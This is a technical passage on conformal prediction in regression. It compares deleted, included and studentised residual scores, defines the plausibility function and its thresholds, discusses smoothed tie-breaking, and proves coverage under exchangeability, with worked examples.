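In least squares, the leverage hᵢ is the only number needed to convert observation i's included residual into its deleted residual. It is the amount by which the fitted value at xᵢ moves when yᵢ increases by 1, and it depends only on the features. For a line through the origin, it is xᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared x values, so the leverages of the five observations are 1/19, 1/19, 4/19, 4/19 and 9/19.

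The link between the residuals follows from a short argument.

1. Let p be the prediction at xᵢ from the fit that leaves observation i out.
2. Suppose yᵢ had been equal to p. Adding the observation would not have changed the fit, because the line that was already best for the others would pass exactly through it. The fitted value at xᵢ would still be p.
3. The actual response differs from p by yᵢ − p, so it moves the fitted value from p to p + hᵢ(yᵢ − p).
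4. Subtracting this from yᵢ gives the included residual, (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − p).

Since yᵢ − p is the deleted residual,

deleted residual = included residual / (1 − hᵢ).

For the candidate in the example, 1 − h = 10/19, and dividing 10d/19 by 10/19 gives d. One fit is therefore enough to find all the deleted residuals.

The same argument works for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and for its kernel version, which can fit curves. *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) gives the relation for the kernel version but uses "leverage" to mean the multiplying factor, which is 1 − hᵢ here.

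Other loss functions have no exact identity of this kind. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) derives a large-sample approximation, R ≈ D − cᵢψ(R), where R is the included residual, D is the deleted residual, ψ is the derivative of the loss, and cᵢ plays the role of the leverage. With squared error, ψ(R) is proportional to R, so the formula again makes R a fixed fraction of D. In the paper's setting, the cᵢ all approach a common value as the sample grows. The conversion between D and R is then nearly the same for every observation, so using included or deleted residuals makes little difference to the ranking.

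### The two scorings agree for a sample mean

Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. If all the leverages are equal, leaving each observation out of its own fit divides every residual by the same number, so the order stays the same.

The sample mean is the simplest case. Suppose there are no features, the bag B contains n numbers with mean m, and z is the number to be scored. The mean of all n+1 numbers is (nm + z)/(n+1), so

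z − (nm + z)/(n+1) = n(z − m)/(n+1).

The deviation computed with the observation included is n/(n+1) times the deviation computed with it deleted. This factor is the same for all n+1 numbers, so the two scoring methods rank them identically and produce the same region at every level.

Shafer and Vovk apply the included version to the 19 counts by Czuber's students, which sum to 314. A candidate z deviates from the mean of all 20 numbers by |314 − 19z|/20, and an old count zᵢ deviates by |314 + z − 20zᵢ|/20. At the 95% level, the region contains every z whose deviation is no larger than the largest deviation among the old counts, so it runs from 10 to 214/9, or about 23.8. With deletion, every denominator is 19 instead of 20, and the limits are the same.

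### They disagree for a regression line

In regression, leverage usually varies with the features. Observations whose features are far from the rest have more influence on the line, so including them in the fit reduces their residuals by a larger factor. In the example, the candidate's included residual is 53% of its deleted residual, compared with 95% for the observations with x = 1.

At y = 9, so that d = 3, this difference changes the ranking:

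| Observation | Deleted residual | Included residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| (1, 3) | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| (2, 3) | 2.47 | 1.95 |
| (2, 5) | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| (3, 9) | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| Scores at least as large as the candidate's | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With deletion, only the candidate's own score reaches 3.00, but with inclusion, the score of (2, 3) is higher than the candidate's, so the plausibility of 9 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Above the prediction, the candidate has the highest score when y is at least 8.11 with deletion, but only when y is at least 10.75 with inclusion.

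This contradicts a remark in Shafer and Vovk's tutorial. After describing how to include the new observation when fitting a least-squares line, they say that inclusion "does not change the prediction regions". The preprint and the published version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* contain the same sentence. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, repeat the claim and extend it to "some other regression line". They correctly derive the common factor n/(n+1) for the mean, then say that an analogous result holds for regression. But regression has no common factor unless the leverages are equal.

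Shafer and Vovk had in mind a line with an intercept, and the example has none, but the intercept makes no difference to the objection. Their own iris example, which used included residuals, shows this. Converting these to deleted residuals gives shorter intervals for the petal width of the 25th flower:

| Level | Included residuals | Deleted residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.97 to 2.43 | 1.08 to 2.30 |
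| 92% | 0.99 to 2.36 | 1.09 to 2.26 |

Petal widths in these data have one decimal place, so the 96% interval changes from 1.0–2.4 to 1.1–2.3. This is because the 25th flower has the longest sepal in the sample and the highest leverage, 0.19, while the two flowers whose scores determine the limits have leverages of only 0.04 and 0.05.

Deletion can shorten or lengthen the interval. If the new observation has the highest leverage, deletion raises its score by a larger factor than any other observation's, so the region shrinks or stays the same, whereas if it has the lowest leverage, the region grows or stays the same. Both scoring methods keep their coverage on average over new observations, but they distribute the width differently between typical and unusual features.

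The remark does hold under what Shafer and Vovk call the on-line Gaussian linear model, which the tutorial discusses later. In that model, the features stay fixed and only the responses vary, so the new residual is compared with other values it could have taken at the same xₙ₊₁. The leverage is the same for all of these values, so dividing by 1 − h does not affect the comparison. Under exchangeability, the new residual is compared with residuals from observations with different features, whose leverages can differ.

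### Studentised residuals

A compromise is to divide the included residual by the square root of 1 − hᵢ. This gives the studentised residual, apart from a common scale factor that does not affect the ranking. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, describe it as half-way between the deleted and the ordinary (included) residual.

If the errors in a least-squares model are independent with the same variance σ², the square root gives the studentised residual variance σ² at every x. The included residual instead has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ) and the deleted residual has variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ), so inclusion makes high-leverage observations look too ordinary and deletion makes them look too strange. In the example, the candidate's included residual has standard deviation 0.73σ and its deleted residual has 1.38σ.

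At y = 9, the studentised score of the candidate is 2.18 and that of (2, 3) is 2.19, so the plausibility is again 2 of 5, as with inclusion. From y = 9.05 upwards, the candidate has the highest studentised score.

Studentising also protects against extreme leverage, which can ruin either of the other scorings. Suppose the new observation in the example had x = 6 instead of 3, so that the prediction is 12 and the candidate is 12 + d. Its leverage is 36/46. With inclusion, the candidate scores 10|d|/46, while the larger of the scores of (2, 3) and (2, 5) is (46 + 12|d|)/46. The candidate can never have the highest score, however large |d| is, because it moves the line so much that one of the old observations always scores higher. An 80% region would therefore contain every real number. With deletion, the candidate's score is |d|, which is the highest once |d| exceeds 1.53.

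Deletion has the same problem when an old observation has extreme leverage. Adding (10, 20) to the original four observations, with the new x again at 3, leaves the slope at 2 and the prediction at 6. When the analyst removes (10, 20), the candidate strongly influences the line through the remaining points, and a small change in slope makes a large difference at x = 10. The deleted residual of (10, 20) is 30|d|/19, which is larger than the candidate's |d| for every d other than 0, so with six observations in the augmented data, no candidate's plausibility falls below 2/6. Inclusion works well here because (10, 20) keeps the candidate from moving the line much.

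Burnaev and Vovk give a condition that rules out the first kind of problem for ridge regression with included residuals. With a single feature and no penalty, the square of the new x must be smaller than the sum of the squares of the old ones. That sum is 10 in the example, so a new x of 3 meets the condition (3² = 9) but a new x of 6 does not (6² = 36). Under their assumptions, which include a fixed number of features and independent draws, the problem disappears once the sample is large enough.

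Vovk and colleagues prove a stronger result for studentised residuals in kernel ridge regression. As the candidate increases, its signed studentised residual increases relative to that of every old observation, whatever the leverages are. They made the studentised version their main one for this reason. However, *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (2025) points out that an observation has a leverage only in a fit that includes it, so studentised residuals are not available in split conformal prediction, where the scored observations are held out.

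There is little evidence on which scoring gives the smallest regions in practice. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) calls the literature inconclusive, but reports that studentised scores did better than the other two in its neural-network experiments. For least squares with many observations and few coefficients, the choice usually matters little, because the leverages sum to the number of coefficients (1 in the example) and most of them must therefore be small. Studentised residuals are a reasonable default when some observations have unusual features and the model provides leverages. For a flexible model that doesn't provide leverages, deletion is safer than inclusion if the analyst has time to compute the extra fits.

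### Why both scorings are valid and a mixture is not

Both scorings fit the definition of a non-conformity measure. The deleted residual compares z with a fit to B. The included residual adds z to B and compares z with a fit to the enlarged bag. The included residual is still a function of a bag and an observation, and it does not depend on the order of the bag. The leave-one-out procedure can therefore use it unchanged, because the measure puts the removed zᵢ back before fitting.

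Shafer and Vovk also note, correctly, that anything an analyst can obtain by scoring observations against a bag that contains them is also obtainable by scoring them against a bag that does not, with a suitably changed measure. The stronger claim that the measure can stay the same does not hold for regression. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) treats the two residuals as separate scores, the in-sample and the out-of-sample prediction error, and the same coverage guarantee applies to each.

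The guarantee requires that swapping two observations also swaps their scores. This holds if all the scores are deleted residuals or all are included residuals, but not if the last observation gets a deleted residual and the others get included ones, because an observation's score then depends on its position.

The example shows how much this can reduce coverage. Suppose the true response at x = 3 is 8 and the five observations were equally likely to arrive in any order. An 80% region should miss the last response with probability at most 1/5.

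| Observation | Deleted residual | Included residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| (1, 3) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| (2, 3) | 2.07 | 1.63 |
| (2, 5) | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| (3, 8) | 2.00 | 1.05 |

The observation (2, 3) has the highest score in each column, so a rule that uses the same column for all five observations misses only when (2, 3) comes last. A mixed rule takes the last observation's score from the deleted column and the other scores from the included column. It misses when (2, 3) comes last, because 2.07 is higher than all the other scores. It also misses when (3, 8) comes last, because 2.00 is higher than the largest of the other scores, 1.63. Its coverage for these five observations is therefore 60% instead of 80%.

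The reverse mixture, which uses an included residual for the candidate and deleted residuals for the old observations, is safe in least squares. Including the candidate in the fit can only reduce its score, so the region contains the one obtained by using deleted residuals throughout, but it may be much larger than necessary.

A more common mistake is to use the overfitted margin, which compares the new error with residuals from a fit to the old observations alone. In the example, all four old observations lie exactly 1 away from the original line. Any response further than 1 from the prediction would then count as the most extreme of the five, whereas under deletion it would have to be more than 2.11 away. A large sample does not fix this if the model also has many features. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) notes that intervals built from ordinary residuals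 are generally not valid in that setting, and Amann gives a similar warning about intervals based on fitted errors. Leave-one-out residuals computed from the real data alone, as in the jackknife, reduce the overfitting, but they never involve the candidate, so they lack the exact symmetry of full conformal prediction.

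## The plausibility function and the region cut from it

The plausibility function gives each candidate value y a number between 0 and 1. The number is the share of the n+1 non-conformity scores that are at least as large as the candidate's own:

pl(y) = (number of i from 1 to n+1 with μᵢ ≥ μₙ₊₁) / (n+1).

In the four-observation example, with the new observation at x = 3, a candidate of 9 has the highest deleted residual of the five, so pl(9) = 1/5. A candidate of 8 has the second highest, so pl(8) = 2/5. The prediction region at level 1−α contains every candidate y with pl(y) > α.

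### One function, several names

Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, call pl(y) the p-value of y, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the conformal p-value. The 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer also uses "conformal transducer". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses that term for the function that takes a sequence of observations and returns p-values. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, prefer "plausibility contour", partly because they find its interpretation clear. Hong and Nasreddine say "plausibility function", in the spirit of a 2016 paper by Martin and Lingham.

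In the theory of belief functions, a plausibility function assigns numbers to sets of values, and its plausibility contour assigns them to single values. Cella and Martin keep this distinction. Hong and Nasreddine's plausibility function takes one value at a time, so it is a contour in the terminology of belief functions.

### A test of whether the new response equals y

The plausibility pl(y) is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new response equals y. The test statistic is the score of the last observation, and pl(y) is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a score at least as large as the observed one.

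Shafer and Vovk derive the p-value by conditioning on the bag, which is the n old observations and (xₙ₊₁, y) without their order. Under exchangeability, each observation is equally likely to have come last, so the last score is equally likely to be any of the n+1 scores. The probability that it is at least as large as the candidate's score is the share of scores at least that large, which is pl(y). The analyst rejects y if pl(y) ≤ α, and the region contains every value not rejected.

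Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same calculation as a permutation test, which compares a statistic with its values under all orders of the data. Five observations have 120 orders, and each observation comes last in 24 of them. For y = 9, the last score reaches 3.00 only in the 24 orders that put the candidate last, which gives 24/120 = 1/5. An observation's score does not depend on the order of the others, so the analyst needs five scores instead of 120.

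A low plausibility can occur because y is wrong, but also because the data are not exchangeable or the new features are unlike any in the data. Gammerman and Vovk give an example from classification, with 7,291 training images of handwritten digits. For one test image of a 6, the p-values of all ten digits lay between 0.32% and 1.43%. The digit 4 had the highest p-value, so the prediction was wrong, but the low maximum was a sign that the image was unusual. They call this maximum the credibility of the prediction.

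Absolute residuals in regression give no such warning, because some candidate always has plausibility 1. Gammerman and Vovk's other summary for classification, confidence, is one minus the second-highest p-value. It is also of little use in regression, because values right next to the best candidate are equally plausible and confidence is therefore typically 0. Gammerman and Vovk recommend reporting regions at several levels instead.

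### Steps, floor and peak

Since pl(y) is a count divided by n+1, it can only take the values 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), …, 1. It changes when the candidate's score rises above or falls below another score. If the candidate's score passes two scores at the same y, pl changes by 2/(n+1).

The plausibility can never be 0 because the candidate's score is always at least as large as itself. If an analyst leaves the candidate out of the count and divides by n instead of n+1, the value can reach 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, once y is more than 2.11 from the prediction of 6, no old observation has a deleted residual as large as the candidate's, so the share of old scores is 0. This rule would therefore report 3.89 to 8.11 as a 99% region, although the correct calculation gives that interval a level of only 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar mistake in permutation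 tests based on randomly sampled orders. Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that omitting the extra 1 from such p-values can greatly increase the number of false rejections.

With absolute residuals, pl reaches 1 at the ordinary prediction f̂(xₙ₊₁), because a candidate there has a deleted residual of 0, the smallest possible value. In least squares, the included residual is also 0. The old residuals are usually above 0, so pl normally equals 1 on an interval around the prediction.

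With other measures, pl may never reach 1, because even the candidate's lowest possible score can be higher than some of the old observations' scores. The quantile measure max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)} is an example. If L = 20 and U = 34 at the new features, the candidate's lowest score is −7, at y = 27. An old observation in the middle of a range 30 units wide scores −15, so it counts as more typical than any candidate, and pl stays below 1.

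The plausibility function pl may also have no peak or several. If there are no features and M(B, y) = y, pl starts at 1 for low candidates and never rises. For the 19 counts by Czuber's students, it is 1 up to y = 10, 3/20 at 22 and just below it, and 1/20 above 22. If instead the old responses are 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the measure is the distance to the nearest other response, pl is 1 at 1.5 and 9.5 but only 1/5 at 5.5, so a region can consist of separate pieces.

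The function pl is not a probability density, although its graph can look like one. The area under a density is 1, but the area under pl is infinite because pl never falls below 1/(n+1). Changing the unit from thousands of euros to euros also divides the density at every price by 1,000, but it doesn't change the plausibility based on least-squares residuals.

### The plausibility function in the example

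We again write the candidate as y = 6 + d, so its deleted residual is |d|. To find pl, we need the values of d at which this score overtakes each of the others.

For positive d, the score of (2, 3) is at least as large as the candidate's if

(19 + 6d)/15 ≥ d, or 19 ≥ 9d, or d ≤ 19/9.

Similarly, the limit for (1, 1) is 19/15, and the limit for both (1, 3) and (2, 5) is 19/21. For negative d, the observations above and below the line exchange roles, because each x in the data has one response 1 unit above the line and one 1 unit below it. The function pl is therefore symmetric around 6.

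With included residuals, a candidate at distance |d| from the prediction has the score 10|d|/19, and the four limits are 19/16, 19/13, 19/7 and 19/4. The table shows the distance at which pl takes each value.

| pl(y) | Deleted residuals | Included residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 19/21 (0.90) | up to 19/16 (1.19) |
| 4/5 | never | up to 19/13 (1.46) |
| 3/5 | up to 19/15 (1.27) | up to 19/7 (2.71) |
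| 2/5 | up to 19/9 (2.11) | up to 19/4 (4.75) |
| 1/5 | beyond 19/9 | beyond 19/4 |

With deletion, pl drops from 1 straight to 3/5, because the candidate overtakes two observations at once.

### Where to cut

For an 80% region, α is 0.2, and the analyst keeps every candidate with pl above 1/5. Deleted residuals give |d| ≤ 19/9, or the interval [3.89, 8.11]. Included residuals give |d| ≤ 19/4, or [1.25, 10.75], which is more than twice as wide. Studentised residuals give an interval of intermediate width, [2.96, 9.04]. The endpoints belong to the region because ties count towards a candidate's plausibility.

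The inequality pl(y) > α must be strict. If the 80% region also included candidates with pl(y) = 0.2, it would be the whole line.

Hong and Nasreddine use a threshold that looks different. They keep y if pl(y) exceeds

tₙ(α) = ⌊(n+1)α⌋/(n+1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. This gives the same region. Write pl(y) as j/(n+1), where j is a whole number. Then pl(y) > α means that j > (n+1)α, and a whole number exceeds (n+1)α exactly when it exceeds (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 4 and α = 0.25, the rounded threshold is 0.2. Since pl cannot lie strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, cutting at 0.2 or at 0.25 keeps the same candidates.

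If ties have probability zero, the rounded threshold is the exact probability that the region misses the response. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021), which applies split conformal prediction to responses that are whole curves, uses this to show that the coverage exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(m+1), where m is the number of held-out observations. The same arithmetic applies to full conformal prediction with n in place of m. A region built from four observations at a nominal level of 75% therefore has coverage of 80%.

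Many papers define the region by a cutoff on the scores instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues keep y if its score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n old scores, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. They prove that this rule gives the same region, since pl(y) = 1 − m/(n+1), where m is the number of old scores strictly below the candidate's. At the 80% level in the example, k is 4, so the cutoff is the largest old score. This is 2.07 for y = 8, which is in the region, and 2.47 for y = 9, which is not. The cutoff changes with the candidate in full conformal prediction, but in split conformal prediction it is the same for every candidate.

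Whatever the non-conformity measure, pl is never less than 1/(n+1). If α is below 1/(n+1), every candidate therefore has pl above α, and the region is the whole line. With four observations, this happens at every confidence level above 80%.

### Regions at every level from one curve

Regions cut from the same plausibility function are nested. If a candidate has pl above 0.4, it also has pl above 0.2, so the 60% region lies inside the 80% region. The analyst can compute pl once and read off every level:

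| Level | Deleted residuals | Included residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.89 to 8.11 | 1.25 to 10.75 |
| 60% | 4.73 to 7.27 | 3.29 to 8.71 |
| 40% | 5.10 to 6.90 | 4.54 to 7.46 |
| 20% | 5.10 to 6.90 | 4.81 to 7.19 |

With five observations, there are at most five different regions, counting the whole line. Any level above 60% and up to 80% gives the 80% region. With deletion, the 40% and 20% regions are also the same, because pl never equals 4/5.

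Conversely, the regions determine the plausibility function, since pl(y) is the smallest α at which the region excludes y. With deletion, the candidate 7 has plausibility 3/5, so it is in the 60% region but not in the 40% region.

Prediction regions at different levels are guaranteed to be nested only if they use the same non-conformity measure. In conformalized quantile regression, an analyst might estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% region and the 25% and 75% quantiles for a 50% region. The two pairs of quantiles define different measures with different plausibility functions, so part of the 50% region can lie outside the 90% region.

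### Plausibility curves for a fitted spline

Cella and Martin illustrate the function with 200 simulated observations. The features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the responses are

Y = sin³(2πX³) + 0.1ε,

where ε follows Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. The true curve is almost flat at first, rises to 1 near x = 0.63, falls to −1 near x = 0.91 and returns to 0 at x = 1. They estimate it with a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, with 12 degrees of freedom. The measure is the absolute deleted residual.

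Each new x has its own plausibility function because it produces different augmented data. Cella and Martin plot these functions at several values of x, together with the observations. Each function reaches 1 at the fitted curve, as they also note when they repeat the example in their 2022 paper. Cutting each function at the 95% level gives an interval, and the intervals at neighbouring values of x form a band around the curve.

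With n = 200, pl changes in steps of 1/201 (about 0.005), so its graph looks much smoother than in the example with four observations. The threshold is ⌊201 × 0.05⌋/201 = 10/201, so a candidate is in the band if 11 or more of the 201 scores, including its own, are at least as large as its score. The leverages average about 0.06, so deleted and included residuals should give similar bands, except perhaps near the ends of the range.

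An analyst who knew the true curve and the noise distribution would use an interval of ±0.26 around the curve at every x. Cella and Martin show a single data set and do not count how often the band contains new responses, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

### Breaking ties at random

The steps in pl make the plain method slightly conservative, and ties can make it more so. A randomised version, which the literature calls smoothed, removes both effects. The analyst draws a number τ uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and computes

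pl_τ(y) = (number of scores above the candidate's + τ × number of scores equal to it) / (n+1).

The scores equal to the candidate's include its own, so there is always at least one. Setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary plausibility function.

At the true response, pl_τ is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. Without ties, the number of scores above the last one is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, n. Adding τ spreads each value evenly over an interval of length 1, and together the intervals fill the range from 0 to n+1. If m of the scores are equal, the last observation is one of them with probability m/(n+1), and pl_τ is then uniform over an interval of that length. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) states this result for scores with any distribution.

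The region based on pl_τ therefore misses the response with probability exactly α. Gammerman and Vovk add that when responses are predicted one at a time, with each revealed before the next prediction, the errors of the smoothed method are also independent of one another.

Filling the gaps between the steps differently can invalidate the guarantee. Deng and Fu examine a rule that spreads pl evenly down to the next lower value attainable with the given old scores, instead of over the block of equal scores. The two rules agree when there are no ties, but in an example with three old scores and frequent ties, the alternative gives a value of at most 0.75 with probability 0.763, so at level 0.75 it rejects true responses too often.

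In the four-observation example, the plain region at the 90% level is the whole line. In the smoothed version, only the candidate's own score counts when the candidate is far from the prediction, so pl_τ is τ/5, which exceeds 0.1 if τ is above 0.5. Half the time the region is the whole line, and half the time it is the 80% region from 3.89 to 8.11. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%, the average of 100% and 80%, but neither region is a useful 90% interval.

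Without ties, smoothing amounts to choosing at random between two neighbouring plain regions. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) gives a similar example, in which one set has 91% coverage and a smaller one has 89%, and choosing between them with equal probability gives 90%. If (n+1)α is a whole number, smoothing changes nothing. Otherwise it lowers the coverage by less than 1/(n+1). In the spline example, with 200 observations, the plain coverage is 191/201, or 95.02%, so smoothing would gain almost nothing.

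When many scores tie, smoothing can change the coverage substantially without making the regions useful. If the measure gives every observation the same score, pl_τ equals τ for every candidate, so the region is the whole line with probability 1−α and empty otherwise.

The main objection to randomising is that two analysts with the same data can report different regions. Cella and Martin find this a legitimate concern and include the smoothed version only for theoretical interest. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where a patient would not want a diagnosis to depend on a random seed. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) replaces the random number in classification scores with one computed from the data by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same set. An analyst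 could choose τ this way too, but τ would then depend on the data, so the proof of exact coverage would not apply.

A second objection is that the prediction set can be empty. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) warns that a random number inside a classification score can remove the last label and leave the user with nothing to act on. This is unlikely in regression with absolute residuals, because pl_τ is at least n/(n+1) at the ordinary prediction, so the region can be empty only if α is that large, far above the levels analysts use. But the maximum of pl_τ may still be just below 1, and Cella and Martin's reading of plausibility as belief requires it to equal 1.

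Randomising helps least with the underlying problem in small samples, where it is most tempting. Deng and Fu study many simultaneous tests based on one small set of held-out scores, where the floor of 1/(n+1) can make any rejection impossible. Smoothing can make rejections possible again, but they conclude that it does not generally replace a larger sample. "Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes" reports that when each class was calibrated separately, randomised sets had exact coverage but were still too large to be useful. For a regression interval that someone will act on, the non-randomised version is the better default, because its result is reproducible and its extra coverage is small except in very small samples.

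## Why the region covers the response, and what coverage leaves out

A conformal region at level 1−α contains the next response with probability at least 1−α, provided that the n+1 observations are exchangeable and the non-conformity measure does not depend on the order of the observations it compares against. The guarantee holds for every sample size and distribution. But the probability is an average over data sets and features, so coverage can be far below 1−α for a particular data set or a particular kind of flat.

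### From exchangeable data to coverage

The region contains the true response yₙ₊₁ exactly when its plausibility, pl(yₙ₊₁), exceeds α. To prove coverage, we therefore only need to show that pl(yₙ₊₁) is at most α with probability at most α.

1. Take the true response as the candidate. The augmented data are then the n+1 actual observations. The analyst doesn't know which candidate this is, but the region contains the response exactly when this candidate passes.
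2. Reorder the observations. Since M ignores the order of the bag, each observation keeps its score and carries it to its new position.
3. Exchangeable observations have the same joint distribution in every order. By step 2, so do their scores.
4. Call an observation extreme if at most α(n+1) of the scores, counting its own, are at least as large as its own. At most α(n+1) observations can be extreme. To see this, take the extreme observation with the lowest score. Every extreme observation scores at least as high as this one, and at most α(n+1) observations do.
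5. By step 3, every position is equally likely to hold an extreme observation. The n+1 probabilities add up to the average number of extreme observations, which is at most α(n+1), so each probability is at most α. The last observation is extreme exactly when pl(yₙ₊₁) ≤ α.

In the small example, if the true response at x = 3 is 8, the five observations have deleted residuals of 1.39, 0.72, 2.07, 0.47 and 2.00. The plausibility is 3/5, 4/5, 1/5, 1 or 2/5, respectively, depending on which observation comes last. In a random order each of these values has probability 1/5, so the plausibility is at most 0.2 with probability exactly 0.2.

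The argument works for each bag separately, so the miss probability is at most α even for someone who knows which n+1 observations occurred but not their order. Shafer and Vovk use this to extend the guarantee to an analyst who predicts one response after another from a growing data set. Successive predictions use mostly the same data, but with high probability the long-run fraction of misses does not exceed α by much.

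### How far coverage can exceed the target

Without ties, exactly j observations are extreme, where j is α(n+1) rounded down, so the miss probability is j/(n+1). Rounding down removes less than 1, and therefore

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Ties among the scores remove the upper bound on coverage. A constant measure is the extreme case, and fewer ties have a smaller effect. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 irises and predicted the species of the last flower in each at the 92% level. With a measure based on the average sepal length of each species, the region contained the correct species 918 times. With a nearest-neighbour measure, whose scores tied more often, it did so 959 times. The nearest-neighbour regions were also less informative, because 795 of them contained both species, compared with 477 for the other measure.

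### Data that drift

If the data drift, step 3 fails. Suppose every response is higher than all the earlier ones, and the analyst uses the largest of the first 19 responses as a 95% upper bound for the twentieth. The twentieth response always exceeds the bound, so the coverage is 0%.

Departures from exchangeability in real data are usually milder. Shafer and Vovk tested 95% regions on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, predicting each digit from all the earlier ones. The last 2,007 images differ systematically from the first 7,291. In the original order, the error rate was 5.2% on the first part and 8.4% on the second. After a random shuffle, it was 5.0% and 5.1%.

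The shuffle worked because it mixed the later images into the earlier ones. An analyst predicting next year's prices can't mix them into the old data, and shuffling the old data alone doesn't make the new observation resemble it. Shafer and Vovk note that statistical tests can detect such departures from exchangeability, and that whether an 8% error rate is acceptable when the target was 5% depends on the circumstances.

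### A measure tuned on the old responses alone

Step 2 fails if the analyst sets the measure using the old responses but not the candidate. For example, the analyst could score each of the 19 counts from Czuber's students by its distance from 16, the midpoint between the smallest count, 10, and the largest, 22. The highest old score is 6, so the supposed 95% region runs from 10 to 22. But a new draw from a continuous distribution falls outside the range of 19 old draws with probability 2/20, so a region built this way has only 90% coverage.

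As with the overfitted margin, swapping an old value with the new one could change the fit, which here is the midpoint. Scoring each of the 20 values, including the candidate, by its distance from the midpoint of the other 19 widens the region to 10 to 24 and restores the 95% guarantee.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that symmetry is not strictly necessary. They treat conformal prediction as a permutation test of whether the augmented data are exchangeable. Such a test is valid for any statistic, as long as the analyst recomputes the statistic for every order of the data. They view symmetry as a computational shortcut that avoids going through all the orders, though the data must still be exchangeable.

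### Why every valid method reduces to a conformal one

Shafer and Vovk prove the converse of the coverage theorem. If a valid method ignores the order of the old data and gives nested regions, a conformal method can match or improve on it. The proof uses the fact that when the original method predicts each of n+1 observations from the other n, its regions can exclude at most α(n+1) of them.

The improvement can be strict. With four old responses, the interval from the smallest to the largest has 60% coverage. Suppose a cautious analyst reports this interval at levels up to 50% and the whole line at higher levels. If each value's score is the highest level at which the analyst's region excludes it, a value outside the range of the others scores 0.5 and any other value scores 0. A candidate beyond the old range scores 0.5, as does the old response at the opposite end, so the candidate's plausibility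 is 2/5. The conformal region is therefore the finite interval at every level up to 60%, while the analyst reports the whole line at levels above 50%.

Tibshirani and colleagues derive a version that drops the nesting condition and considers a single level. An observation scores 1 if the rival excludes it and 0 otherwise. By the counting limit, at most a share α of the observations score 1, so an excluded candidate has plausibility at most α. An included candidate scores 0 and has plausibility 1. The conformal region therefore matches the rival's. If the rival depends on the order of the old data, the same argument works with the permutation test over all orders. Tibshirani and colleagues trace the reasoning to results on hypothesis tests by Jerzy Neyman, Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé from the 1930s to the 1950s.

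The counting limit requires the rival to be valid for all exchangeable data. A two-toss example in the paper's appendix shows that validity for independent draws is not enough. We can turn the example into a rule that predicts the second toss of a coin will repeat the first. For independent tosses with probability p of heads, the rule is right with probability p² + (1−p)², which is at least 50% for every p. But for an exchangeable pair of tosses that tend to differ, with probability 0.10 for two heads and 0.10 for two tails, it is right only 20% of the time. The rule isn't conformal, because it misses in both orders when the tosses differ, and a conformal region at the 50% level can miss in at most one of them.

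### Which conformal method gives the shortest regions

Tibshirani and colleagues identify the best measure, which the converse does not do. They show that, for any fixed distribution of independent observations with a positive density, it is 1/p(y | x), where p is the true conditional density of the response. With random tie-breaking, this measure gives the smallest average region of any method that is valid for all exchangeable data. The result holds at every sample size, while earlier results of this kind mostly described the limit of large samples. Peter Hoff in 2023 and Nick Koning and Sam van Meer in 2025 had published related finite-sample versions.

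The proof treats the size of a region as an error rate. Suppose the possible responses lie in a bounded range, and we draw a fake response uniformly from it. The probability that the test fails to reject the fake is then the average share of the range inside the region. The smallest valid region therefore corresponds to the test that best detects fakes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, that test ranks observations by the ratio of their density under the fake distribution to their density under the true one. The fake response has constant density, so this is the same as ranking by 1/p(y | x).

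The theorem supports the density-based measures, but it gives no assurance about a poor estimate of p, which can lengthen the regions.

### How 90% on average can hide 50% for some flats

Three kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse:

- Average coverage is the probability that the region contains the response, over the old data and the new observation together. This is what the theorem provides.
- Coverage given the training data is the share of future responses that the regions will contain once the analyst has collected one particular set of n observations.
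- Coverage given x is the probability that the region contains the response for new observations with one particular set of features.

Suppose that 80% of flats are studios and 20% are penthouses, and that the analyst has a very large held-out sample and knows the average price of each kind. Studio prices lie within 10 thousand of their average and penthouse prices within 50 thousand, with every deviation in those ranges equally likely. Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals uses a single margin c for all flats. A margin between 10 and 50 covers every studio and a share c/50 of penthouses, so 90% average coverage requires

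0.8 + 0.2 × c/50 = 0.9,

which gives c = 25. The region covers 100% of studios and 50% of penthouses. Someone who buys only penthouses gets a "90%" interval that is wrong half the time.

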